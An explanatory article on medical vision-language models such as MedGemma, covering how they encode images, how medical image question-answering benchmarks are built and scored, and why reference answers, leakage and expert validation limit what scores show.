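# Medical Vision-Language Models: Evaluating Image Question Answering and the Reliability of Clinical Summaries

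## What medical vision-language models are asked to do

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Medical versions work on X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides of tissue, and photographs of the skin, eye or throat. Some answer questions about an image, a task called visual question answering. Others draft a radiologist's report or summarize a patient's file for a busy doctor. Often one model does all of this. For example, Google DeepMind's *MedGemma* page suggests using a single model to classify images, report on them, answer questions about them and summarize text.

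Most of what we know about the quality of these models comes from test scores, and interpreting a score requires some knowledge of how the model works and how testers grade its output.

### From picture to text

MedGemma is a convenient example because Google releases it openly and documents its design. It adapts Gemma, Google's family of general-purpose open models, to medicine, and it turns an image into text in three steps.

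An image first goes through an encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers recording features such as edges, textures and shapes. According to the *MedGemma 1 model card*, Google trained the encoder separately on chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and tissue slides. The encoder takes each image at 896 by 896 pixels and converts it into 256 tokens. A token is the unit of input a language model processes, usually a word or part of one, so an image takes up about as much of the model's input as a long paragraph.

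Next, a learned layer maps the image vectors into the language model's input space. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, call this layer a connector in their brain-scan model. In its simplest form, the layer multiplies each vector v from the image encoder by W, a table of numbers learned during training. The result, h = Wv, has the same length as the vectors that represent words. The image vectors and the question's word vectors then form a single sequence.

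The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image vectors h₁ to h₂₅₆, the words of the question and the tokens it has written so far. It picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The model has also learned from medical text which answers usually follow which questions, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the image will affect the answer more than these learned patterns do.

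Three-dimensional scans need an extra step because the encoder accepts only two-dimensional images. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the newer version splits a CT or MRI volume into slices and encodes up to 85 of them, for a maximum of 21,760 tokens. If a volume has more than 85 slices, the software selects 85 at even intervals. The model therefore receives only a quarter of the slices in a 340-slice scan, and a lesion small enough to fall between the selected slices is missing from the input.

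### One patient, six kinds of output

An invented case shows what people want from medical vision-language models. A patient writes to a clinic on a Friday evening. Her throat has hurt for four days, mostly on the left, and swallowing is painful. Since yesterday she has also had a fever and trouble opening her mouth. Penicillin gave her a rash as a child. Something at the back of her throat looks wrong, but she can't name it, so she attaches a photograph, which shows a swollen left tonsil. She asks whether she can wait until Monday.

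The narrowest output is a yes/no answer. Given the photograph and the question "Is the left tonsil enlarged?", the model should answer "yes". Multiple-choice questions allow a slightly wider range of answers. Using only the message and the photograph, the model chooses whether the photograph shows a mouth ulcer, a swollen tonsil, a swollen lip or a lump in the neck. A computer can mark both formats by comparing the model's answer with an answer key.

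In free-text question answering, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list of options. Asked "What does the photograph show?", it might reply "The left tonsil is swollen", "Enlarged palatine tonsil on the patient's left", or a paragraph containing either statement among others. All of these could be right, so a marker has to decide what counts as the same answer.

A question summary is a short restatement of what the patient is asking, written for the clinician who will reply. Here it might read: "Four days of left-sided sore throat with fever, painful swallowing, difficulty opening the mouth and a visibly swollen left tonsil; past rash with penicillin. Can examination wait until Monday?" The summary should include everything the clinician needs to answer her, including one fact that appears only in the photograph. *CLIPSyntel* (Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) defined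 the task as taking a patient's text and an image and producing a concise summary that draws on both. Its worked example is also a patient who can describe trouble near the tonsils but cannot name it.

Suppose a doctor sees the patient that night, suspects an abscess beside the tonsil and orders a CT scan of the neck. The radiologist then writes an image report, which lists the findings, including relevant normal ones, and gives an overall interpretation. A model that drafts such a report isn't given a specific question to answer, so it must select which findings to report. Some systems now use more than the current scan. For example, the one in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) drafts reports from images, earlier studies and clinical context.

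Two days later the patient goes home, and her family doctor receives a record summary, which condenses the notes, reports and treatment from her stay. The source records may be entirely text and many pages long. If the summary omits the penicillin rash, the doctor could prescribe penicillin and harm her.

These outputs are harder to test the more the model must decide on its own. A yes/no answer can go wrong in only one way, but a summary of a patient's record can include a false statement, leave out an important fact, or get every fact right and still make the important one hard to find.

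### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare models. Each item includes one or more images, a question, any answer options, and a reference answer, which researchers treat as correct when scoring. Some reference answers come from specialists and others from existing reports or labels.

For questions with answer options, the usual score is accuracy, which is the number of answers that match the reference divided by the number of questions. A model that matches the reference on 130 of 200 questions scores 65%.

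How good a score of 65% is depends on the chance rate, the accuracy expected from random guessing. With k options the chance rate is 1/k, so it is 50% for yes/no questions, 25% for four options and 20% for five. In EyePACS, one of the benchmarks in Google's documentation, the model must sort photographs of the retina into five grades of diabetic eye disease. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 64.9%, about 45 points above chance. The same score on yes/no questions would be only about 15 points above chance. The general model from which Google built MedGemma scored 14.4% on EyePACS, which is below the 20% chance rate.

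A model that keeps giving the same answer can score below chance if that answer is rarely right or, more misleadingly, above chance if it is often right. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) includes a task in which models had to identify the type of MRI sequence in a set of brain scans. MedGemma 1.5 gave the same answer for 99.8% of the scans, and its ranking of the sequences was no better than chance. If nine in ten scans had been of that type, the model would have scored about 90% without distinguishing between them. A careful reader therefore compares a model's score with both the chance rate and the score it would get by always giving the most common answer.

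The number of items also matters. AfriMed-QA, a text benchmark that Google uses, has a test set of 25 questions, so each question is worth four percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88% and the larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. They differ by three questions, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one model over the other.

Free text needs a different scoring rule because two correct answers seldom match word for word. Common rules count the words an output shares with the reference, or extract the medical findings from both texts and compare them. Some researchers use another language model to grade the output. The scores from all three methods can be mistaken for accuracy.

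### What the models can do at the end of 2026

The best general models have little room left to improve on written exam questions. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.98 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 0.76 on the text part of the harder MedXpertQA. Small open models score lower but are improving quickly. Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026, and Google Research's *Introducing MedGemma 2* describes two sizes, one for servers and one for smaller devices, both able to call medical software tools. The small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026).

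None of these exam questions includes an image. The ranking of the models is less settled when images are included, as Google's comparison of MedGemma 1.5 with Gemini 3 Pro shows. Gemini 3 Pro is a much larger general model, and Google has since followed it with Gemini 4.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance rate | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Exam questions, text only | 25% | 69.1% | 95.1% |
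| DermMCQA | Name the skin condition | 25% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
| PathMCQA | Identify or grade cancer on tissue slides | 11% to 33%, by item | 70.0% | 59.1% |
| EyePACS | Grade diabetic eye disease | 20% | 76.8% | 63.4% |

MedGemma 1.5, the small specialist, scores far below Gemini 3 Pro on the exam but beats it on tissue slides, retinal images and classifying conditions in MRI volumes, where it scores 64.7% to 55.5%. This is partly because MedGemma 1.5 had trained on 167,674 other examples from the same MRI collection, and its developers had adjusted their prompts by hand to suit the model. Of the older benchmarks it lists, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* marks only MedXpertQA as data that played no part in the model's development. On the full version of that benchmark, which mixes text and image questions, MedGemma 1.5 scored 26.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%. Training on the kind of image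 a model will be used on is a sensible way to build a specialist, but the winning scores come from kinds of data the model was trained on, and a hospital with different scanners should expect lower ones.

Other specialist models have done even better in their own fields. Zhao and colleagues' brain-scan model beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 points. A Chinese group trained DAMO RADAR, a model for abdominal CT scans, by matching scans to radiologists' reports, organ by organ. According to *一个模型能识别146种病症，登上《科学》后开源* (赵, 2026), a news report on the group's paper in *Science*, the researchers tested the model on 146 conditions, and its average accuracy exceeded that of 23 of 26 radiologists.

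In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three board-certified radiologists were more accurate than every system tested on a balanced set of chest X-ray questions. This doesn't contradict the earlier result favoring machines, since the body part, the models and the task all differ. Together, the two results make general statements about "AI versus radiologists" nearly worthless. The field's models are also heavily concentrated on chest X-rays and on single types of image, according to a count in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, whose developer markets its own product by contrast with these models.

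### When a score is evidence of clinical ability

If a model scores 90% on a benchmark of items like the tonsil question, the score alone does not show that it can assess a photograph of a throat. That also depends on three things we can't learn from the score.

The reference answers have to be correct, but someone who writes them from the photograph alone, without examining the patient, can get them wrong. Some phones save pictures from the front camera as mirror images. If hers had done so, her swollen left tonsil would appear to be on the right, the reference answer would give the wrong side, and any model that worked out the correct side from her message would lose a point.

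The model also has to base its answer on the evidence. In the multiple-choice version, the message mentions a sore throat and painful swallowing, and only one of the four options fits those symptoms well. A model could choose "swollen tonsil" without the photograph and still get full marks on a question meant to test whether it can read the image. Dolatabadi (2026), in *OpenMedReason*, argues that clinical use requires reasoning grounded in the image as well as a correct final answer, and offers a benchmark that scores perception, medical knowledge and rationale separately instead of combining them in a single accuracy figure.

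Finally, the scoring rule has to reflect clinical meaning. If the reference answer to the free-text question is "The left tonsil is swollen," the answer "The right tonsil is swollen" shares four of its five words but names the wrong side. "Enlarged palatine tonsil on the patient's left" is correct but shares only three. A rule that counts shared words would score the wrong answer higher. A similar problem can arise with real reports. When Google scored MedGemma 4B on chest X-ray reports by the overlap of findings with the radiologists' versions, the basic model got 29.5 and the version trained to follow instructions got 21.9. Google attributes the drop to a different reporting style. That may well be correct, but the score could also have dropped this way if the second version had started to miss disease.

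## Where the questions and correct answers come from

Doctors wrote some of the reference answers in medical image benchmarks after looking at the images. More often, software generated the questions and answers from captions or reports written for other purposes, without using the images. An answer marked wrong may therefore conflict with a doctor's judgment, a caption or a program's output, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

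### Questions that clinicians write

*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) describes VQA-RAD, for which clinicians asked the questions that naturally occurred to them and supplied the answers. The images came from MedPix, an open online database. The dataset has 3,515 question-answer pairs on 104 head scans, 107 chest X-rays and 104 abdominal CT images, each from a different patient, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*.

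Each correct answer in VQA-RAD is a clinician's judgment of one picture, which is about as direct as a reference answer gets. But the head and abdominal images are single slices, whereas a radiologist would scroll through the whole scan. The official test set has only 451 questions, so ten lucky guesses can raise a score by more than two percentage points. *BPI-MVQA* points out that many of the answers mean the same thing but are spelled differently, so a strict comparison would mark some correct replies wrong.

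### Questions made from captions

Because clinicians' time is expensive, some datasets take their questions and answers from the captions of published figures. According to *Feasibility Study of CLIP-Based Key Slice Selection in CT Images*, researchers built PMC-VQA by collecting images and captions from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and having ChatGPT write the questions and answers. The result was about 227,000 items. PathVQA also draws on captions, but covers pathology images. It has 32,799 question-answer pairs on 4,998 images, according to *Vision–Language Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imagery*.

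When questions are generated from captions, the correct answer comes from the caption, which was written for readers who had the whole article. For example, a language model could easily turn the invented caption "Lung metastasis from kidney cancer, two years after surgery" into the question "Where did this tumor originate?" with "kidney" as the answer. The scan shows a round spot in the lung, but the tumor's origin is known from the patient's history, which the test item leaves out.

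Some captions contain no usable answer. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) reports PathVQA items with the question "what does this image show?" and the reference answers "this", "two nipples" and "nice photo of syndactyly". No sensible answer would match "this" exactly. Syndactyly means fused fingers or toes, so a model that replied "fused fingers" could be right and still fail an exact match.

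### Templates filled from labels

*MIMIC-Ext-MIMIC-CXR-VQA* (Bae, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) avoids loose wording by using 48 question templates for MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. One template is "Is there [finding] in the [body part]?" Software fills the gaps with terms such as "lung cancer" and "left lung", then looks up the answer in a table that holds a 1 or a 0 for each of 563 such combinations. With paraphrases from GPT-4, this produced 377,391 items, which are available on the PhysioNet data site.

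On this route, an answer is correct if it matches the table. A machine extracted the table's entries for the training images, and four radiologists refined the entries for the 500 test images by hand. Bae and colleagues still list label errors and ambiguities among the known limitations. These can arise when a report is uncertain, as in a sample sentence from *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). A table of ones and zeros cannot record that uncertainty.

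In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), Google researchers checked a different set of labels extracted from reports on the same X-rays. They had a language model reread the test-set reports and flag every label it disagreed with, 1,378 in all. Three radiologists then reviewed the flagged labels, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The original label was right in 19% of cases and the language model's in 66%. The 19% figure applies only to the disputed labels, but it means that more than 1,100 labels in the test set were wrong. The radiologists judged the labels against the written reports, so a corrected label would still miss a fracture that the report's writer had missed.

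### From a report sentence to a multiple-choice item

Templates give repetitive questions. For ReXVQA, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o write questions freely from whole radiology reports. They gave it only the text because they worried that it would invent findings if shown the images. The reports and X-rays came from four US health systems.

Suppose a radiology report says, "Small right pleural effusion, decreased since the prior film; no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air around the lung). Turning this sentence into a test item takes five steps, and each can introduce an error.

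1. A radiologist writes the sentence with the earlier film and the referral note at hand. Anything the radiologist overlooks stays missing from then on.
2. GPT-4o breaks the report into bullet points: a small right effusion, a decrease, no pneumothorax. If the radiologist had written "possible effusion" and the bullet dropped "possible", a doubt would become a fact.
3. GPT-4o turns a bullet into a question with four options. From "no pneumothorax" it might write "Which of these is absent?" and offer pneumothorax, pleural effusion, rib fracture and enlarged heart. The radiologist didn't mention the ribs, presumably because they looked normal, so "rib fracture" is also a right answer. From "decreased" it might ask how the effusion has changed, which nobody can tell from the new film alone.
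4. Software checks the format, applies some tests of content and removes questions that closely resemble others. A question with two right answers can pass all of this.
5. A radiologist reviews a sample, and the rest go into the benchmark unread.

One review found the mistakes mentioned in step 3. In that review, 10.8% of questions had more than one valid answer, usually because they asked about absent findings. Another 6.7% contained needless comparisons, 5% needed clinical correction and 3.3% mentioned findings that weren't in the report. These percentages fit the preprint's sample size of 120 (13, 8, 6 and 4 questions), but not the 220 given in the published version by Pal and colleagues.

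Pal and colleagues then rewrote their instructions to GPT-4o and added checks, and a later study of 300 questions found two errors. When they compared 200 questions with the X-rays themselves, one didn't match. This is a large improvement, although the published version mentions a review of only 520 of the dataset's 694,841 questions, fewer than one in a thousand.

Other groups have found similarly few copying errors. Radiologists read all 3,291 questions that GPT-4o wrote for the test set of *GEMeX* (2024), another chest X-ray benchmark, and corrected about ten answers. In *CliQ-RRG* (2026), experts checked 500 question-answer pairs from MIMIC-CXR and found problems in 33, but 21 of these had only minor wording problems. Six left out a finding, two contained an invented one and one named the wrong side.

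Language models can now copy facts out of a report quite reliably, but few projects check whether the image shows those facts. *3D-RAD* (2025), a dataset of questions about CT scans, is a partial exception. Eight graduate students rated each sampled question for "visual verifiability" on a scale from 0 to 5. They worked from the question and the written report, so they could judge whether a scan could show the fact, but not whether this scan did.

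### The ReXVQA reader comparison

ReXVQA is best known for comparing models with doctors. Its questions cover about 160,000 chest X-ray studies. About 36% of the questions concern the presence of a finding, and slightly more concern the absence of one. Another 21% ask for the most likely diagnosis, 6% ask for a location, and under 1% ask for a measurement.

On a private test set of 41,007 questions, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 83.24%. The runner-up, Janus-Pro-7B, scored 66.56%, and LLaVA, at 26.61%, did little better than guessing among the four options. MedGemma scored highest on questions about whether a finding is present (85.21%) and lowest on questions about diagnosis (76.71%).

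Pal and colleagues also gave 200 randomly sampled cases to three radiology residents in their third or fourth year of training. The reported percentages correspond to 198 scored questions, which gives these counts:

| Reader or model | Correct of 198 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 166 | 83.84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 154 | 77.78% |
| Resident 3 | 153 | 77.27% |
| Resident 2 | 138 | 69.70% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 131 | 66.16% |
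| Resident 1 | 130 | 65.66% |
| LLaVA | 49 | 24.75% |

Pal and colleagues overstate this result when they call it the first time that AI "consistently exceeds expert human evaluation" in reading chest X-rays. MedGemma beat the best resident by 13 questions out of 198. With that many questions, each score has a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way, so luck could explain much of the gap. Luck can't easily explain MedGemma's lead over the other two residents. But residents are still in training, and the three board-certified radiologists in the chest X-ray study described earlier outscored every system in that study.

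A resident gets a point for agreeing with GPT-4o's version of another radiologist's report. If the resident notices a trace of fluid that the first radiologist thought too minor to mention, the resident loses the point. The residents agreed with one another more than with the models, so some of their shared "errors" may be honest disagreements with the report. The study can't separate these from real mistakes because nobody established the truth independently, for example from a CT scan of the same patients.

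### Examination and quiz items

Examination questions and journal quizzes usually come with a patient's story, which most of the datasets above lack. MedXpertQA has 2,000 expert-level questions with images. Researchers have also built benchmarks from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and *JAMA*'s Clinical Challenge. Each question's author and editors decide the correct answer.

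Problems often come from the incorrect options. When an author writes the correct answer carefully and the others hastily, the difference shows in the wording. If the options for the throat photograph were "mouth ulcer", "swollen lip", "neck lump" and "left-sided abscess beside the tonsil, displacing the uvula", most people would choose the last one without looking at the photograph.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested how much such shortcuts help. They trained a model to guess the answer from the options, some features computed from them and the name of the dataset, without the question or the image. It scored 51.66% on the *JAMA* items, where chance was 24.95%. It also beat chance on the *New England Journal* items and MedXpertQA, but by smaller margins.

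A guesser trained to use these cues shows that they exist, but ordinary models might ignore them. To test this, Wang and colleagues took 306 items in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest, and had GPT-5.4 edit the options to remove the difference while keeping the image, question and correct answer the same. Across 17 model configurations, accuracy fell by an average of 6.58 points. The models switched mainly to the wrong options that had been edited, as expected if they had been relying on length. Part of the drop may have another cause, since a longer wrong answer can also be more plausible.

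### One picture or a whole case

Radiologists seldom diagnose from one image and one sentence. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedThinkVQA, which is designed to resemble clinical practice more closely. It contains 8,067 cases from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection of radiology teaching cases, with an average of 6.62 images per case, compared with 1.43 in MedXpertQA.

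For each item, the model receives a short clinical history and all the images, and must choose the most likely of five diagnoses. In the test set of 720 cases, the average case includes more than two types of imaging, such as X-ray and MRI, and 30% include follow-up scans. The correct answer is the case's final diagnosis. The wrong options come from the alternatives that the case's author had considered, so they are plausible.

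A typical VQA-RAD task is to say whether one slice shows a particular finding, whereas MedThinkVQA requires a model to work out which of several images matter, put them in order and relate them to the patient's history. The best model Yao and colleagues tested, Claude 4.6 Opus, scored 57.2%, and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 31.8%. Chance is 20%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

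That 57.2% probably understates how well the model would do on ordinary cases. Yao and colleagues removed 137 cases whose histories gave away the diagnosis, and then more than 1,200 that groups of text-only models could all solve. When a case had too many wrong options, they preferred to keep those that an OpenAI model had wrongly chosen. These choices are reasonable for testing image reading, but real patients often have a history that points straight to the answer.

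The models seem weakest at reading the images. In their conference slides, *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 41 to 50 points when models also received the expert's written summary of the scans. Some of that gain may have come because the expert already knew the diagnosis when writing the summary.

MedThinkVQA also has a wording problem. Before filtering, the correct diagnosis was the longest option in over half the cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Yao and colleagues removed items to reduce this, but in the later audit, a guesser that saw only the answer options still scored 57.78%, slightly more than Claude did with the images. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the guesser had trained on this kind of item, but the result is still a concern for a benchmark meant to require images.

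### Patients' posts and blank answers

DermaVQA pairs photographs patients took of their own skin, and their written questions, with free-text replies from medical experts. WoundcareVQA does the same for wounds. Each image comes with the patient's history, and the photographs have the poor lighting and odd angles of real use. However, the reference answers are opinions from experts who could not touch the skin, ask a follow-up question or order a biopsy, and two doctors may give different but equally sensible replies.

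*DermaVQA-DAS* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) added questions with fixed options to make scoring easier. Two dermatologists drew up a form with 72 questions on features such as the site, size, color and texture of the problem. The form repeats some questions for each affected area, for a total of 137 fields. Three medical annotators filled in the form, and the majority answer became the reference.

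On 21 cases, the annotators' accuracy, the share of fields on which they matched, was 0.93, but their F1 score was only 0.51. F1 is lower because it ignores fields that both annotators left blank, which accuracy counts as matches. If one annotator fills in *a* fields, the other fills in *b*, and they give the same answer in *m* fields, then F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*).

An invented example gives almost the same pair of numbers. Two annotators go through 100 fields. Most patients have one affected area, so both annotators leave 86 fields blank. Both fill in the other 14 and give the same answer in 7. They match on 86 + 7 = 93 fields, so accuracy is 0.93, but F1 is 14 / 28 = 0.50 because they agree on only half of the fields they filled in. A model that left the whole form blank would match either annotator on 86% of fields. Kappa also addresses this problem, by subtracting the agreement expected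 by chance.

In Yim and colleagues' tests, the models' scores also depended on where the answer could be found. All six models scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on whether the skin itches, which a photograph can't show but a patient often mentions. They scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on the color of the affected skin, which the photograph does show.

### When test items leak into training data

Even a perfect reference answer is of little use for testing a model that saw it during training. Researchers call this leakage, and its two forms are easy to confuse.

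One problem arises when a dataset's builders divide it badly between training and test sets. Google's *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* reports that 202 of the 203 test images in VQA-RAD's official split also appear in the training set with other questions. Some test questions are paraphrases of training questions with the same answer. A model trained on the official training set can therefore do well by remembering the images. The Google researchers made new splits in which the training and test sets share no images. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) describes a stricter method, assigning each patient to the training or the test set before writing any questions.

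Leakage can also happen because companies train models on text and images from all over the internet, including published benchmarks. Outsiders rarely see that training data, so they need indirect tests. The most successful one that Xu and colleagues tried relies on the order of the questions. They computed the probability a model assigns to the whole dataset in its published order, then did the same for 10,000 random shuffles. If the published order is more probable than nearly all the shuffles, the model was probably trained on the file, because otherwise that order should be treated like any other.

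Xu and colleagues found that all five medical and general models they tested on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a large collection of medical image questions, preferred the published order of the questions. BLIP-2, an older model with no known training on medical questions, did not. On PathVQA, one model also seemed to recognize the order, but so did BLIP-2, so they concluded that the effect came from how PathVQA groups its questions by source slide.

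VQA-RAD passed this test for every model, and Xu and colleagues recommend it as the safer choice. Their advice fits models that have never trained on VQA-RAD. The dataset is one of the worst choices for a model trained on its official training set, which shares 202 images with the test set.

### How many reference answers are wrong

Some errors are obvious to anyone with medical training. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a text question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The dataset listed the ninth nerve as the answer, but the fifth controls the chewing muscles. Medical students found the question and removed it.

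Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong and a model is always marked wrong on those items. A model that gets 60% of the other items right will have an apparent error rate of 43%, and about one in nine of those errors will come from the key. A model that gets 97% of the other items right will have an apparent error rate of about 8%, and nearly two-thirds of those errors will come from the key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar effect with everyday photographs, where between 42% and 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images that had been flagged as mislabeled.

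*From Small to Large* (2026) reports the largest recent audit in medicine, which covers text questions. Claude Opus 5.5 examined the published answers to 612 questions, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models missed. A second reviewer was told to defend the published answers. Objections to 125 answers, about a fifth of the sample, survived this review, but the sample was chosen to include likely problems and no doctor checked the result. Dropping those 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the ranking.

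Audits of medical image benchmarks are smaller. Wang and colleagues sorted 70 model errors on their own cleaned-up benchmark by main cause, attributing 29 to faults in the item or the data, 21 to faulty reasoning, and 15 to misread images. Because they looked only at errors, we can't use these counts to estimate what share of all items is faulty. While grading model answers to 108 image questions for *Aloe-Vision* (2026), medical experts removed three questions as ambiguous, but their task didn't include working out each correct answer afresh.

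A proper estimate would need specialists to re-answer a random sample of items from several image benchmarks, with access to each patient's biopsy results or later scans. None of these audits did that, so a lead of two or three points between strong models on a medical image benchmark could come from wrong reference answers as easily as from skill.

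## What expert validation establishes

Benchmark papers often describe their items as "expert-validated", but this label alone does not prove that the answers are right. It can mean that an expert wrote the item, read a sample of items that someone else wrote, gave the same answer as another expert, or checked the answer against independent evidence such as a biopsy or the patient's later course.

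Suppose the reference answer for the throat photograph is "abscess beside the left tonsil". If a doctor wrote the item, we know one doctor believed the answer. If a second doctor approved 100 of the benchmark's items, this one may not have been among them. If two doctors looked at the photograph separately and both answered "abscess", it probably does suggest one. We know the abscess was there only if a surgeon drained pus from the spot.

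Independent evidence is scarce. According to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, an expert's reading is often the only reference standard available for chest X-rays. Independent evidence can also provide answers that experts can't reliably determine from the image. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers judged from magnified skin images whether 184 melanomas had begun to invade deeper tissue. They matched the pathology report only 67% to 76% of the time. A benchmark built on those reports would have well-founded answers, but it would ask for distinctions that most readers can't reliably see in the images.

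### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the items. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

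Two doctors might each judge the same 100 items valid or faulty and agree on 92. The agreement expected by chance would be 0.905 (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) if each called 95 items valid, but 0.50 if each called 50 valid.

| | Each calls 95% valid | Each calls 50% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Both say valid | 91 | 46 |
| Both say faulty | 1 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Kappa | (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16 | (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.84 |

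In the first case, the doctors flagged five items each but agreed on only one. A paper that reported "92% agreement" would have shown almost nothing about whether they can recognize a faulty item. But the low kappa doesn't show that the items are bad, since both doctors approved 91 of them. Kappa is also unstable with so few flags. If the doctors had agreed on three of their five flags instead of one, it would have risen to 0.58.

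Real studies fall between these cases. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports. At one hospital they agreed on 97.9% of the reports, but kappa was 0.78 because most reports contained no error. Their agreement on the reports that did contain one, calculated in the same way as F1, was 79%. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two board-certified radiologists whether they accepted the labels on 120 MIMIC-CXR images. The radiologists agreed on only 80%, but since each rejected between 41% and 48% of the labels, kappa was about 0.60. It isn't safe to rank kappas from datasets with such different mixes of answers, so a paper should give the full table of counts.

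### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kappa compares raters with each other, so it can't detect a mistake they share. Suppose the guidelines tell two annotators to mark a heart as enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest. Portable X-ray machines usually take the picture from the front, which makes the heart look bigger than it is. On those films, both annotators will follow the rule and label some of the same healthy hearts as enlarged. Stricter guidelines would raise their kappa without correcting these labels.

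Experts can also share a blind spot when they aren't following guidelines. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) describes a test in which dermatologists looked at magnified skin images that AI models had misclassified. Their accuracy fell well below the usual level, and they identified none of the basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. If a panel of these doctors had written the answer key, they would have labeled the cancers as something else, and the models might have scored well for making the same mistake.

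A high kappa may also measure agreement on the wrong question. In *Who labels best?*, eight radiologists labeled CT reports for blood clots in the lungs and reached a kappa of 0.985. They were agreeing on what the reports said, which is much easier than agreeing on what a scan shows.

### What a spot check can prove

Many datasets are too large to read in full, so experts check a random sample. If a share p of all items is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100, this chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 100 items can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it falls to 1% with 300 error-free items and to 0.1% with 3,000.

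An internist confirmed all 100 answers in a sample for Dolatabadi and colleagues, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit is reassuring for a small benchmark, but in a dataset the size of ReXVQA it would allow more than 20,000 wrong answers.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses half of them, a sample of 100 with no errors found is compatible with an error rate as high as about 6%. Reviewers usually see the proposed answer next to the image, and accepting a plausible answer is easier than working one out. Having experts answer the question before they see the proposed answer is slower, but it tests that answer properly.

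Small benchmarks can avoid the sampling problem. For *Aloe-Vision*, two to four medical experts assessed each of the 105 questions that remained in the test. However, they removed a question only if at least two of them marked it as ambiguous.

Radiologists' time is the main obstacle to expert validation on a larger scale. Rafferty and Rajan say that the radiologists' availability limited their sample. The radiologists in *Who labels best?* needed 43 seconds per report. At that speed, one radiologist would need about four years of full-time work to go through ReXVQA's questions once, without opening the images.

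### How often specialists disagree

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the test set of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists independently labeled each of the 500 test images for nine findings. All five agreed about heart enlargement in only 162 images, and they split three to two in 142. They agreed more often about support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with unanimous labels for 345 images.

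Radiologists sometimes label the same image differently on a second reading. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays twice. A version of kappa that adjusts for rare findings ranged from 0.26 to 1 when the same person reread the images. For a label that is either present or absent, this version equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so 0.26 means the reader gave the same answer 63% of the time. Agreement was higher for descriptive labels than for labels that interpret a finding.

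A biopsy doesn't always settle disagreements between experts, because a pathologist has to interpret it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, examine slides from 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 424 of the lesions (53.5%), but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was non-invasive melanoma. The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital pathologist's in 14.9% of cases.

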